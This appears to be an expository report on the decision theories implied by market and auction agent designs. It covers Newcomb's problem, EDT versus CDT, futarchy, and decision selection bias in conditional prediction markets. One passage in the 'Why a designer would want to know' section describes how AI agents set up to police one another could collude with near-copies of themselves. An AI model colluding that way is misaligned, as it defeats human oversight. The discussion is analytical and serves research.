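# Decision theories implied by market- and aggregation-based agent designs

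## What does it mean for a mechanism to have a decision theory?

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among options based on what an agent believes and wants. Under most of the rules that philosophers and economists discuss, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent assigns each possible outcome a number for its desirability (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability if the agent takes the option, and adds up the results. The two main contenders, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), differ in how they interpret "if the agent takes the option". They agree about most ordinary choices but disagree when, for instance, something in the environment has predicted the choice.

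Some designs for artificial agents include neither EDT nor CDT as an explicit rule. The agents choose actions using prices in a betting market or an auction among competing hypotheses, and their designers never had to choose between those theories. Such an agent still acts in some way when it faces a predictor. Several theorems bear on whether its behaviour amounts to following one of the theories, and whether anyone can tell which one from the construction alone, but there is a fair amount of dispute about both questions.

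### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor that had been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box. Nothing the agent does now changes what the box contains.

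| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays out two arguments from this table. Compare the rows one column at a time, and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whether the opaque box is full or empty. This is the argument from dominance. But the columns are not equally likely for each row. An agent that takes one box will very probably find it full, and an agent that takes both will very probably find the opaque one empty. With a 99% accurate predictor the sums are:

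E[U | one box] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

E[U | both boxes] = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The same arithmetic appears in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020). These figures are the conditional values of the two acts, written E[U | a], the expected utility U given that the agent performs act a. EDT chooses the act with the highest conditional value. Ahmed defends the theory in *Evidential Decision Theory* and gives its advice as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses a predictor that is right nine times in ten and gets $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The 99% figure matters little, because with these prizes taking one box has the higher conditional value at any accuracy above 50.05%.

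CDT starts from the fact that the money is already in place. Let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Since neither act can alter the contents, the same q applies to both:

E[U | do(one box)] = q × $1,000,000

E[U | do(both boxes)] = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking two boxes is better by $1,000 whatever q is. These are the causal values, and CDT chooses the act with the highest one. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents a situation as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. Writing do(a) means that we set the act to a from outside, so we delete the arrows leading into the act and recompute only the act's effects. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition influences both its act and the prediction, so an onlooker who sees the act learns something about the disposition, and through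 it about the box. Setting the act from outside removes the arrow from the disposition to the act, so the act no longer gives the onlooker that information.

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) give formulas for EDT and CDT that differ only in how they weight K, the facts that the act cannot influence. EDT weights K by its probability given the act, Pr(K | a), while CDT uses its unconditional probability, Pr(K).

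MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that the two quantities also require different data. To estimate a conditional value, it is enough to observe similar agents facing the problem and record their acts and outcomes. Estimating a causal value requires an experiment that assigns acts to the agents at random, in a way the predictor cannot foresee. If the predictor does foresee the assignments, the experiment reproduces the correlation it was meant to remove. An agent that learns from its own results is in effect running one of these two studies, often without anyone having decided which.

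Conditional values, unlike causal values, are undefined for an act the agent is certain not to perform, because calculating the probability of an outcome given an act requires dividing by the probability of the act. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) conclude that in Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent that is already certain it will take both boxes cannot evaluate taking only one, so it takes both.

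### The dispute, and the twin

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers get rich. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem happens to reward irrational people, and that a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would also have found it empty after one-boxing. They also cite the smoking lesion problem, which imagines a world where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent who enjoys smoking and applies EDT's formula in the ordinary way will abstain, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing for the agent's health. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but the designs below can be described without taking a side.

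Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT in its modern form, tried to bring it closer to the causal verdicts by requiring that a choice be ratifiable, which Brian Skyrms, in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes as "optimal if chosen". One-boxing fails this test because an agent confident that it will take one box is also confident that the box is full, and so expects to get an extra $1,000 by taking both.

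The prisoner's dilemma produces the same conflict without a predictor. Two players in separate rooms each choose once to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the other player reasons as the agent does, so that their choices match 99% of the time. The conditional values are then $990,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting, the same as for the boxes. The causal value of defecting is $1,000 higher than that of cooperating, because the agent's choice does not affect the other player's. An EDT agent therefore cooperates, and a CDT agent defects.

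A Newcomb-like problem is any decision problem in which something in the environment predicts the agent's choice, or otherwise correlates with it, without being caused by it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the everyday example of self-driving cars. If a car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, other drivers cannot tell which it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may look clearly better. Once a careful model is common, drivers learn that it yields, and they cut in front of it. The outcome then depends on the car's known policy as well as on what it does at a junction.

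### Three designs with no theory written into them

In a decision market, traders bet on how some measure of success will turn out under each available option, and bets on the options not taken are refunded. Trading combines their opinions into one price per option, a forecast of the result if the decision-maker takes that option. The market's output is a choice, normally the option with the highest price. The economist Robin Hanson proposed governing by such markets, under the name futarchy.

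A logical inductor takes in trading strategies and a growing list of proved statements, and aggregates them into a price for every sentence of a formal language. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, treat each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and require that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited gains at these prices while risking only a bounded loss. *Logical Induction* (2016) interprets each price as a probability, so 75 cents means 75% confidence. The prices express beliefs but do not select an action. To get an agent, a designer has to add a rule that turns prices into actions, and that rule can follow EDT or CDT.

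*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) constructs a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) that takes in hypotheses about what to do. Each hypothesis is a program that, in every round, recommends an option and "promises" a reward between 0 and 1 for it. The hypotheses compete in an auction, where each one's bid is limited by the wealth it has built up. The highest bidder determines the act, pays out the reward it promised and collects the reward that follows. The agent outputs the act and an estimate of its reward. It never computes the reward it would have received from an option it passed over.

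### What "this agent follows EDT" can mean

Saying that one of these agents follows EDT could mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Saying that a mechanism has EDT as its decision theory may mean that it computes E[U | a] for each act and performs the act that scores highest. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a person could follow EDT's equation as a procedure, or a programmer could build it into a machine. We can check whether an agent uses this procedure by inspecting its mechanism.

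The claim that an agent follows EDT may be about its verdicts, meaning that it takes one box, cooperates with its twin, and in general does what EDT recommends. We can check this by watching the agent or by proving a theorem about its behaviour. Ahmed draws roughly the same distinction between psychological decision theories, which mention beliefs and desires, and behaviouristic ones, which only relate choices to other choices. Some theorems connect the two by showing that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. But someone can choose as if they held a belief they don't hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a confused bettor whose bets on a coin fit a 60% probability of heads, although the evidence of past tosses has led them to believe 40%.

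The claim that a mechanism has a particular decision theory, such as EDT, may instead be about incentives. The process that trains the agent, or that pays the traders whose prices steer it, may reward whatever EDT would recommend. One can establish this without knowing what the agent has learned to do in response.

An agent's choices do not determine which formula it uses to make them. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that functional decision theory one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does, but for a different reason: it tells an agent to choose as though fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in the predictor's model of the agent. The two theories disagree when both boxes are transparent. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the agent can then see whether the million is there, so its act gives it no further evidence about the contents. EDT now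 favours taking both boxes, while functional decision theory still favours taking one. BRIAs are another example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs learn to one-box and say that they generally side with EDT in simple cases, but add that BRIAs "differ structurally" from the agent a decision theorist would have in mind, because they are not built on expected-utility maximisation.

Knowing that an agent computes E[U | a] is also not enough to predict what it will do, because its choice depends on what it believes about itself. Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a reflective agent knows its own beliefs and desires, and that the predictor based its prediction on these. Given that knowledge, the act provides no new evidence about the box, so the conditional probability of a full box is the same for both acts and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Huttegger builds models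 of deliberation in which this works, but finds that the conflict with causal decision theory returns when the agent expects to carry out its decisions imperfectly.

The policy that earns the most reward can differ from the one an agent learns, as a small example from Bell and colleagues shows. Their agent is a reinforcement learner, a program that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The predictor knows the probability p with which the agent one-boxes, but not how any particular random draw will fall, and it fills the opaque box with probability p. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5, so always one-boxing earns 10 a round and always two-boxing earns 5. The learner estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that followed it, much as evidential decision theory would suggest, but at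 any fixed p the average is 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing. Because two-boxing always has the higher average, a learner that keeps trying both actions can settle only on two-boxing, which earns half as much as always one-boxing.

That is an instance of a general theorem in the paper. If learners of this kind have accurate estimates and settle on a policy, that policy is ratifiable. The strict version requires continued exploration, meaning occasional random trials of each act. An agent that stops trying the second box can keep one-boxing indefinitely because it never collects the evidence against one-boxing. The result also depends on what the predictor can forecast. If it forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, even when the act is chosen at random, the problem becomes an ordinary one for the learner, and the same algorithm learns to one-box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement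 Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to build agents that evaluate whole policies more directly.

### Why a designer would want to know

Artificial agents may meet copies or accurate predictors of themselves far more often than people do, because software is easy to copy and its code can be inspected. MacDermott and colleagues describe a case where this could have serious consequences. Several proposals for keeping AI systems honest have agents police one another, and rely on each agent finding it best to report the others. This puts the agents in a prisoner's dilemma where the overseers want them to defect, but agents that cooperate with their near-copies would collude instead.

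A designer who wrote EDT or CDT into an agent at least knows which problems to worry about. With a market or an auction, nobody chose a decision theory, and how far the designer can extrapolate depends on which of the three claims holds. With a record of verdicts, the designer can predict the agent's choices only in cases like those recorded. A designer who knows the formula can also predict choices in new cases, provided the agent's beliefs are known. A designer who knows only the payments can tell which behavior they encourage, but the agent may not adopt it, and Bell and colleagues' learner does not.

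*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that acts to maximise a score from an overseer, who sets the score by estimating how much utility the act achieved. Each may calculate evidentially or causally, so both the agent's choices and the scores depend on a decision theory. If the overseer sees how much money the agent received in Newcomb's problem, the score depends only on the money, and the agent pursues the money by its own theory. If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the score is a fixed function of the act. Evidential and causal agents then both choose the act with the higher score, and the overseer's theory determines which act that is. An overseer who wants their own theory to determine the agent's choice must therefore set the score before seeing the results. This makes the score less accurate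 and probably slows learning.

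## Would a decision market take one box or two?

A decision market bases its choice on prices, so its behaviour in Newcomb's problem depends on what those prices measure. In *Policy Markets* (1996), Hanson imagined four assets, one for each combination of Bill Clinton winning or losing re-election and a war following or not. Each asset pays $1 only if its combination occurs. If the "Clinton and war" asset trades at 5 cents and the two Clinton assets together trade at 50 cents, the ratio implies a one in ten chance of war if Clinton wins. Hanson described this ratio as an estimate of a conditional probability. EDT uses the same kind of quantity, as do Hanson's later designs.

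### Bets that the market calls off

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2000) proposes a form of government based on such prices. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, W, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each option gets its own market, where people trade a contract that will pay $W once officials have measured W. If the government doesn't adopt that option, trades in its market are cancelled, so buyers get their money back and sellers get their contracts back. In Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when the estimate of welfare if it passes is clearly higher than the estimate if it does not.

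Hanson's paper also applies the idea on a smaller scale. An invented company, OldTek, runs two markets in its own stock. Trades in one stand only if the board dismisses the chief executive by the end of the quarter, and trades in the other stand only if the executive stays. The board must dismiss the executive if the dismissal price is "clearly higher", which could mean that buyers in the dismissal market offer more than sellers ask in the other for 90% of the quarter's last week. A central bank could run three markets, for raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them alone, and raise or lower rates when the market for that change consistently has the highest price.

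The price in such a market follows from the refund. Suppose a trader can pay x for a contract that will pay U, the result of the decision, if the decision-maker picks option a. With probability P(a) the trade stands, and the trader gains E[U | a] − x on average. Otherwise the trader gets x back and gains nothing. So

expected gain = P(a) × (E[U | a] − x)

Traders profit by buying when the price x is below E[U | a], the conditional value of the option, and by selling when x is above it. These trades push x to E[U | a], where trading stops. The probability P(a) changes how much traders can make from a wrong price, but not the price at which trading stops.

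A reader wrote out the same formula in the discussion of *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight. Dynomight objected that traders have different beliefs, so there is no single E[U | a] for the price to settle at, and that a market's activation is itself evidence about what other traders know. Both points matter less in Newcomb's problem than in politics, because every trader knows the rules and the predictor's record.

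The derivation fails when P(a) is zero, because the expected gain is then zero at any price. The discussion of Abram Demski's 2017 post *Futarchy fix* describes how someone could exploit this. A rich trader bets heavily that a policy will turn out badly, which lowers the price so much that nobody tries the policy. The trader then gets all the money back and can place the same bet next time.

### The market in front of the boxes

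Suppose an institution has bound itself to take whichever option has the higher price, and the predictor forecasts what the institution will do. One contract pays the money the institution receives if it takes one box, and the other pays the money it receives if it takes both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever option the institution takes, the prices settle at the conditional values from the standard problem, which are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. The institution therefore takes one box, and the gap is wide enough to meet Hanson's requirement that the price be "clearly" higher.

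Caspar Oesterheld drew this conclusion in a 2017 post, "Futarchy implements evidential decision theory". *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) credits Oesterheld with the result and mentions that the post used Newcomb's problem as its example. The result extends beyond that problem because the prices are estimates of E[U | a] and the institution takes the action with the highest price. The mechanism as a whole therefore carries out EDT's procedure, even if no participant has heard of EDT.

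A decision market would take one box only if the predictor forecasts the decision itself. The predictor that Bell and colleagues study knows only the probability of each act. If traders also knew that probability, the decision would tell them nothing more about what is in the opaque box, so they would price two-boxing higher and the market would take both boxes.

### What happens to traders who reason causally

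A market full of causal decision theorists would not necessarily take both boxes, because each trader chooses whether to buy a contract at the going price, not which boxes to take. To the trader, the institution's choice is an event to forecast, like the weather. Buying a one-box contract at $900,000 causes the trader to own something that pays $990,000 on average if the trade stands, so CDT and EDT both recommend buying it. The two theories could disagree about the purchase only if the trade were large enough to settle the institution's choice, and the dispute over markets that decide alone is partly about such trades.

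Suppose a trader nevertheless quotes the causal values of the two acts, and stands ready to buy or sell at those prices. If the trader gives the opaque box a probability q of being full, the quotes are q × $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 more for both. Other traders buy whichever contract is too cheap and sell whichever is too dear, which leads to these average losses on each contract:

| q | Quote for one box | Loss if the institution takes one box | Quote for both boxes | Loss if the institution takes both |
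|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $980,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $490,000 | $501,000 | $490,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $0 | $991,000 | $980,000 |

The two losses add up to $980,000 in every row, so the trader cannot avoid them by choosing a better q. But in each round, only the trades on the chosen option stand. Traders who are nearly sure the box is full will quote $991,000 for both boxes. If their quotes prevail, the institution takes both boxes and the traders overpay by $980,000 per contract.

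The top row is harder to reconcile with the claim that the traders' theory makes no difference. If everyone quotes $10,000 and $11,000, the institution takes both boxes, the two-box quote is accurate, and the market refunds every bet on the one-box contract, so no trader loses money and the mistake can last. It ends when a trader who knows the predictor's record and has enough money bids the one-box price above $11,000, which is profitable because each of those contracts is worth $990,000 once the institution takes one box. The payout rule therefore rewards conditional pricing whatever theory the traders hold, but it punishes causal pricing only when the institution picks the option that the causal traders have mispriced.

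*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes the argument about losses with a different example, a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would do slight harm. But if traders believe a market would approve such extravagance only when the economy is strong, approval is evidence of a strong economy, and contracts that depend on approval are worth more. A trader who priced in only the harm would sell them too cheaply.

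Hanson disagrees, arguing in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances* (2025) that prices reflect whichever decision theory the traders use, "probably causal". If traders use different theories, he expects the most accurate one to win out. But in a called-off bet on Newcomb's problem, accuracy means forecasting what the institution receives in the rounds where the trade stands. Conditional values forecast this best, so by Hanson's own test the causal quotes should lose.

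Hanson has a better argument at the end of the same post. If a decision-maker first gathers all the relevant information and then decides mechanically, the decision cannot be evidence of anything beyond what went into it, so the evidential and causal values are the same. This is close to Jeffrey and Eells's claim that a reflective agent already knows whatever the predictor relied on. The argument applies to traders who have all of that information, but those who lack some of it still learn something about the box from the decision, and their prices will differ accordingly. Hanson seems less concerned with the distinction between evidential and causal values in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, where he says that there is "simply no need" to assess the causal relation between a policy and its result, because the mechanism elicits expected values and the decision-maker only has to compare them.

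### An election and a nuclear strike

Conditional pricing wins a million dollars in Newcomb's problem, but the same property can mislead a decision-maker when the correlation comes from somewhere else. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines American voters choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush while North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-Un, threatens a nuclear strike. Rebels may overthrow Kim first. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and everyone knows them:

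| State | Does Kim fall? | Who wins? | Is there a strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | No | Clinton | No |
| 3 | No | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | No | Bush | No |
| 5 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 6 | Yes | Bush | No |
| 7 | Yes | Bush | No |

By assumption, the winner doesn't affect whether there is a strike. If someone intervened to change the election result, the last column would stay the same, so the causal probability of a strike is 2/7, or about 29%, whichever candidate wins.

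The market lists four contracts, one for each combination of winner and outcome, and each pays $100 if its combination occurs. "Clinton and a strike" happens in one state of seven, so it trades at about $14.29. The two Clinton contracts together trade at $42.86, and dividing $14.29 by $42.86 gives a one-in-three chance of a strike if Clinton wins. The same calculation for Bush divides $14.29 by $57.14 and gives one in four. Hanson's paper shows that these ratios measure the same thing as the prices of called-off bets. A called-off contract paying $100 for a strike would trade at $33.33 in the Clinton market and $25 in the Bush market.

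The gap arises because Clinton wins in two of the four states where Kim survives but in only one of the three where he falls, so a Clinton victory is evidence that Kim is still in power. Voters who read the prices as advice will elect Bush to reduce a risk that their votes cannot affect. With the numbers as given, this does them no harm, since the strike is equally likely either way. But if they thought Clinton even slightly better in some other respect, they would be giving up that advantage for no gain.

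Several readers found the example contrived, and one pointed out that if voters follow the market, the winner no longer depends on whatever tied the election to Kim's survival, so the figures of one in three and one in four no longer hold. The example works best for a market that observers consult but that doesn't influence the election. Anders_H's preferred remedy relies on the same effect. The government commits to letting the market alone choose the president, and bets on the loser are reversed. Whether this makes the prices causal is disputed. In Newcomb's problem, however, putting the market in charge would not remove the correlation, because the predictor is forecasting the market's own decision.

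Anders_H also considers running separate markets for the case where Kim falls and the case where he survives. If he falls there is no strike, and if he survives the chance of a strike is one in two under either candidate. Weighting these by the chances of the two cases, 3/7 and 4/7, gives 2/7 for both candidates, which is the causal answer. However, the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of background facts, although a commenter who had published on the problem replied that some causal structures avoid this. The same correction in Newcomb's problem would mean running separate markets for a full box and an empty one. Taking two boxes would have the higher price in each, so the institution would take both.

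The prices can mislead even when the decision does affect the outcome. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* (2024), by the blogger philh, describes a hypothetical law that would raise the probability of some event from 5% to either 8% or 10%, with equal chances. The president will commission a study to find out which, and will sign the law only if the answer is 10%. The market price conditional on signing is therefore 10%, although signing the law without the study would give 9% on average. Hanson calls this decision selection bias and believes that good design can mostly avoid it.

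### Traders who know what is in the box

The $990,000 price for one box assumes that nobody in the market has seen inside the opaque box. A standard philosophical argument for two-boxing imagines someone who has. In the version Schwarz discusses in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, an imaginary friend has inspected the opaque box and would want the agent to take both boxes, whatever it holds. The friend usually cannot pass on what they saw, but in a decision market they can trade on it.

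The following analysis is original to this report. Suppose first that some traders know whether the opaque box is full and trade until the prices reflect this. If the box is full, the one-box contract is worth $1,000,000 and the two-box contract $1,001,000. If it is empty, they are worth $0 and $1,000. The two-box contract has the higher price in both cases, so the institution always takes both boxes. It is still following EDT, but it is now like an agent facing two transparent boxes, and Schwarz notes that EDT and CDT agree in that case.

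A predictor that is right 99% of the time will usually foresee this and leave the box empty. The institution's average winnings then fall from $990,000 to $11,000. The price gap also shrinks to $1,000, or 0.1% of the largest prize. Under a rule like OldTek's, a gap that small might be less than the spread between buyers' and sellers' offers, and the institution would then take its default action.

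Certainty is doing a lot of work here. Suppose instead that the traders receive a tip that is right 99.9% of the time, whether the box is full or empty, and that it carries no information about the decision except through the contents. The prices follow from Bayes' rule, starting from a 99% chance of a full box if the institution takes one and a 1% chance if it takes both:

| What the traders know | Price of one box | Price of both boxes | Choice |
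|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the contents | $990,000 | $11,000 | One |
| A 99.9% reliable tip that the box is full | $999,990 | $910,836 | One |
| A 99.9% reliable tip that the box is empty | $90,164 | $1,010 | One |
| The box is certainly full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both |
| The box is certainly empty | $0 | $1,000 | Both |

The institution still takes one box even with a very good tip, because its decision is still strong evidence about the contents and the extra $1,000 is small next to the million. With these prizes and this predictor, the choice changes only if the tip is wrong less than about once in 99,000 times. If the opaque box held a smaller prize or the predictor were weaker, a less accurate tip would be enough to change the choice.

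Informed traders may also have reasons to keep their knowledge out of the final price. Suppose one trader alone sees that the box is empty. One-box contracts are selling for $990,000 and will pay nothing, so the trader wants to sell as many as possible. But if the selling drives their price below that of the two-box contracts, the institution switches to both boxes and the market reverses the sales. The trader does better to stop just short of that point and let the institution take an empty box. A trader who sees a full box can buy two-box contracts at $11,000 that will pay $1,001,000, but only if the institution takes both boxes, so the trader gains by bidding their price above that of the one-box contracts. A market dominated by a trader who could see into the box would therefore take both boxes when it was full and one when it was empty. Every prediction would be wrong, so the problem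 would no longer be Newcomb's, which assumes a predictor that is 99% accurate.

If the knowledge does reach the price, the institution would be better off without it. This conflicts with Hanson's usual advice, repeated in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), to let people with inside information trade in order to prevent decision selection bias. Here an institution that admits traders who have looked inside the box gives up $979,000 on average, so it should want to exclude them before the predictor makes its forecast. A causal decision theorist could agree. Schwarz notes that it is uncontroversial that someone who can bind themselves to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, and one way to do that is to set up a decision market closed to anyone who has seen the contents.

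## Do prices become causal when they alone decide?

Anders_H's preferred fix for the misleading election market was to let the market itself choose the president, and Hanson recommends much the same. If prices alone determine the decision, no politician or manager can bring private knowledge or motives to it, so the decision should reveal nothing about the world that the prices did not already contain. Critics reply that the final prices themselves contain a good deal of information, and that traders have to bet before they know those prices.

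### Price, information, decision

Hanson's slides for a talk, *Conditional Markets*, list decision selection bias among the difficulties facing markets on whether to move troops, dismiss a chief executive or raise interest rates. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he says the bias arises when traders price each option before information comes out that the decision-maker then uses to decide. If traders foresee that information coming out, they will price each option as it will look in the cases where the decision-maker picks it.

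Hanson gives a fuller account in *Decision Selection Bias*, using the example of a company that may dismiss its chief executive. The company's stock will have one value if the executive stays and another if the executive goes. Traders know only which pairs of values are possible, but the board will see the actual pair and choose the better option. The price of the "stay" contract is therefore an average over only the cases where staying is better, and the "go" price is an average over the rest. This selection favours the option whose value is more uncertain, because the board will take that option only when it turns out well. In Hanson's example, dismissal is better on the traders' information, yet the "stay" contract has the higher price.

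Hanson designed the example as a worst case and drew many other ovals to argue that the problem is rare. But these ovals only test how the bias depends on the oval's shape, so they are weak evidence about how often real decision-makers know something that traders don't.

The remedies follow from the three steps. Besides letting insiders trade, the organisers should announce the decision time shortly beforehand, measure prices over a short, known period, and pay extra for information just before it. Alternatively, the market can make the decision directly. Hanson also suggests making some decisions at random, a separate design with its own difficulties.

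Giving the market the decision does remove one source of bias. Dynomight imagines a board whose chair is rumoured to hate the chief executive. If the chair dismisses the executive, the rumour is probably true, and the chair may go on to damage the company out of spite. So the "go" contract will trade low even if any replacement would do a better job. Once prices make the decision, traders can no longer infer anything about the chair from a dismissal.

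### Dynomight's coins

Dynomight argues that the bias survives this change, and begins with the example of a bent coin. A trader guesses that the coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, so a contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents to them. After the trader buys the contract, a laser scans the coin and a supercomputer works out its true chance of heads. If that chance is above 50%, the seller flips the coin. Otherwise the trader gets a refund.

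The contract is now worth at least 50 cents. The trader's 40% was an average over several possible biases, and the low ones no longer count because they lead to a refund. If the coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads, the average is still 40%, but the contract is worth 60 cents because the flip happens only in the second case. If b is the true bias, the fair price is E[b | b > 0.5]. Dynomight's formula, E[max(b, 0.50)], gives what someone who pays exactly 50 cents should expect to receive, and a reader pointed out that it fails at other prices.

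In the next version, a market replaces the scanner. Other people bid on similar contracts, and the flip goes ahead if the price ends above 50 cents. Dynomight says the trader should still bid more than 40 cents, though probably less than 50. Other traders may know something about the coin, so a high final price is evidence of a high bias.

The last version has two coins, and the market flips whichever has the higher price. Coin A is known to have a 60% chance of heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Anyone choosing a coin now should choose A. But a trader who expects others to find out which kind of coin B is should pay more for B than for A. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the market flips it and the contract pays $1. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, the market flips A and the trader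 gets a refund on B.

How much more depends on how well the market finds out. Suppose that it picks the wrong coin with probability α, whichever kind of coin B is. Then

fair price of B = 0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α)

B is worth $1 if the market makes no errors and 93 cents if it errs 10% of the time. One reader correctly objected that the possibility of better-informed traders is not enough, since they must know enough to outweigh the one-cent gap between the coins. But here they need to know very little, because B is worth more than 60 cents as long as the market errs less than about 49% of the time. Hanson, who analysed the same kind of error, agrees that the price would be far above 59 cents and that nobody should base a decision on a naive reading of it.

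### Why changing the payouts does not help

According to a theorem by Dynomight, changing what the contracts pay cannot repair the incentives in any market that refunds bets on options not taken. In the theorem, a trader pays x, the final market price is Y, and the outcome is Z. The payout can be any function f(x, Y, Z), except that the trader gets x back whenever Y is below some threshold c.

Take two possible sets of beliefs, 1 and 2. They agree that Y has some chance of ending below c, and they agree on that chance. They also agree completely about how Y and Z will behave if Y reaches c. They disagree only about the average of Z in the cases where Y falls short. The expected payout is

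E[f] = x × P(Y < c) + E[f | Y ≥ c] × P(Y ≥ c)

and every term is the same under both sets of beliefs. The trader should therefore make the same bid. But the overall expectation of Z differs:

E₁[Z] − E₂[Z] = P(Y < c) × (E₁[Z | Y < c] − E₂[Z | Y < c])

For example, suppose the market has a 50% chance of ending above the threshold, and the coin has a 60% chance of heads if it does. If the market ends below the threshold, one trader thinks the chance of heads is 20% and another thinks it is 40%. Their overall estimates are then 40% and 50%. A decision-maker wants these overall estimates because they are estimates of the chance of heads if someone simply flipped the coin. No payout with refunds can distinguish between the two traders.

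The first published version required the two sets of beliefs to agree only on the average of Z when Y reaches c. A reader noticed that two distributions with the same average can still give different expected payouts, for instance if f is non-linear in Z. Dynomight then required the whole joint distribution of Y and Z to match when Y reaches c, which repairs the proof without changing the conclusion.

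Another reader objected that a decision market has no fixed threshold, since each option has to beat the price of the other. Dynomight replied that c can also be random, and the proof still holds with f depending on it. The more serious limitation is that the theorem treats the final price as outside the trader's control. It compares beliefs about Y without allowing the bid x to change Y. That suits a small trader, but not one whose bid decides which option wins.

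### The trader whose bid tips the decision

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, made this objection in the discussion of Dynomight's post. Suppose a market is choosing a treatment for a cancer patient, and there is a 1% chance that forthcoming scans will show that amputating the left leg is best. While amputation looks unlikely to win, buying it is nearly free, because the trader will probably get a refund and will make a fortune if the scans favor it. But if amputation is about to win on price before anyone has seen the scans, the trader should sell.

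The same reasoning applies to the bent coin. A trader who thinks the chance of heads is 40% can sensibly pay 45 cents, because the flip happens only if someone else pushes the price past 50. Soares then imagines a trader who accidentally bids the price from 40 cents to 51 with five minutes left. It would be "madness" for this trader to conclude that somebody must have discovered a good coin, because the trader's own bid raised the price, and the trader should sell. Soares argues that nobody should push an option into first place without believing that it deserves to be there. For whoever pushes it there, the option's value given that it wins equals its value if someone simply chose it.

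Dynomight accepted a version of this. A trader who knows that no one else will bid before the close is certain of the final price, and so has every reason to bid honestly. But Dynomight worried that everyone would then wait for the last second, which would be a strange way to pool opinions.

Soares's argument works when the tipping bid comes last, but it fails if information can arrive after that bid, as it can in a market Dynomight later designed. The coins are as before, but coin B's type is secret. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 they close the market and flip the coin with the higher price, on a 2 they reveal coin B's type, and on any other number they do nothing. The close and the announcement are equally likely to come first.

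Suppose coins A and B are both priced at 60 cents, and a trader puts B in front by paying 61. If the close comes before the announcement, the market flips B without that information and the trader loses 2 cents on average. If the announcement comes first, the trader has a 59% chance of gaining 39 cents and otherwise gets a refund. Averaged over the two cases, the purchase makes about 10 cents. The trader therefore profits from tipping the decision towards a coin they believe is worse. Buying B stays profitable until its price reaches about 74 cents.

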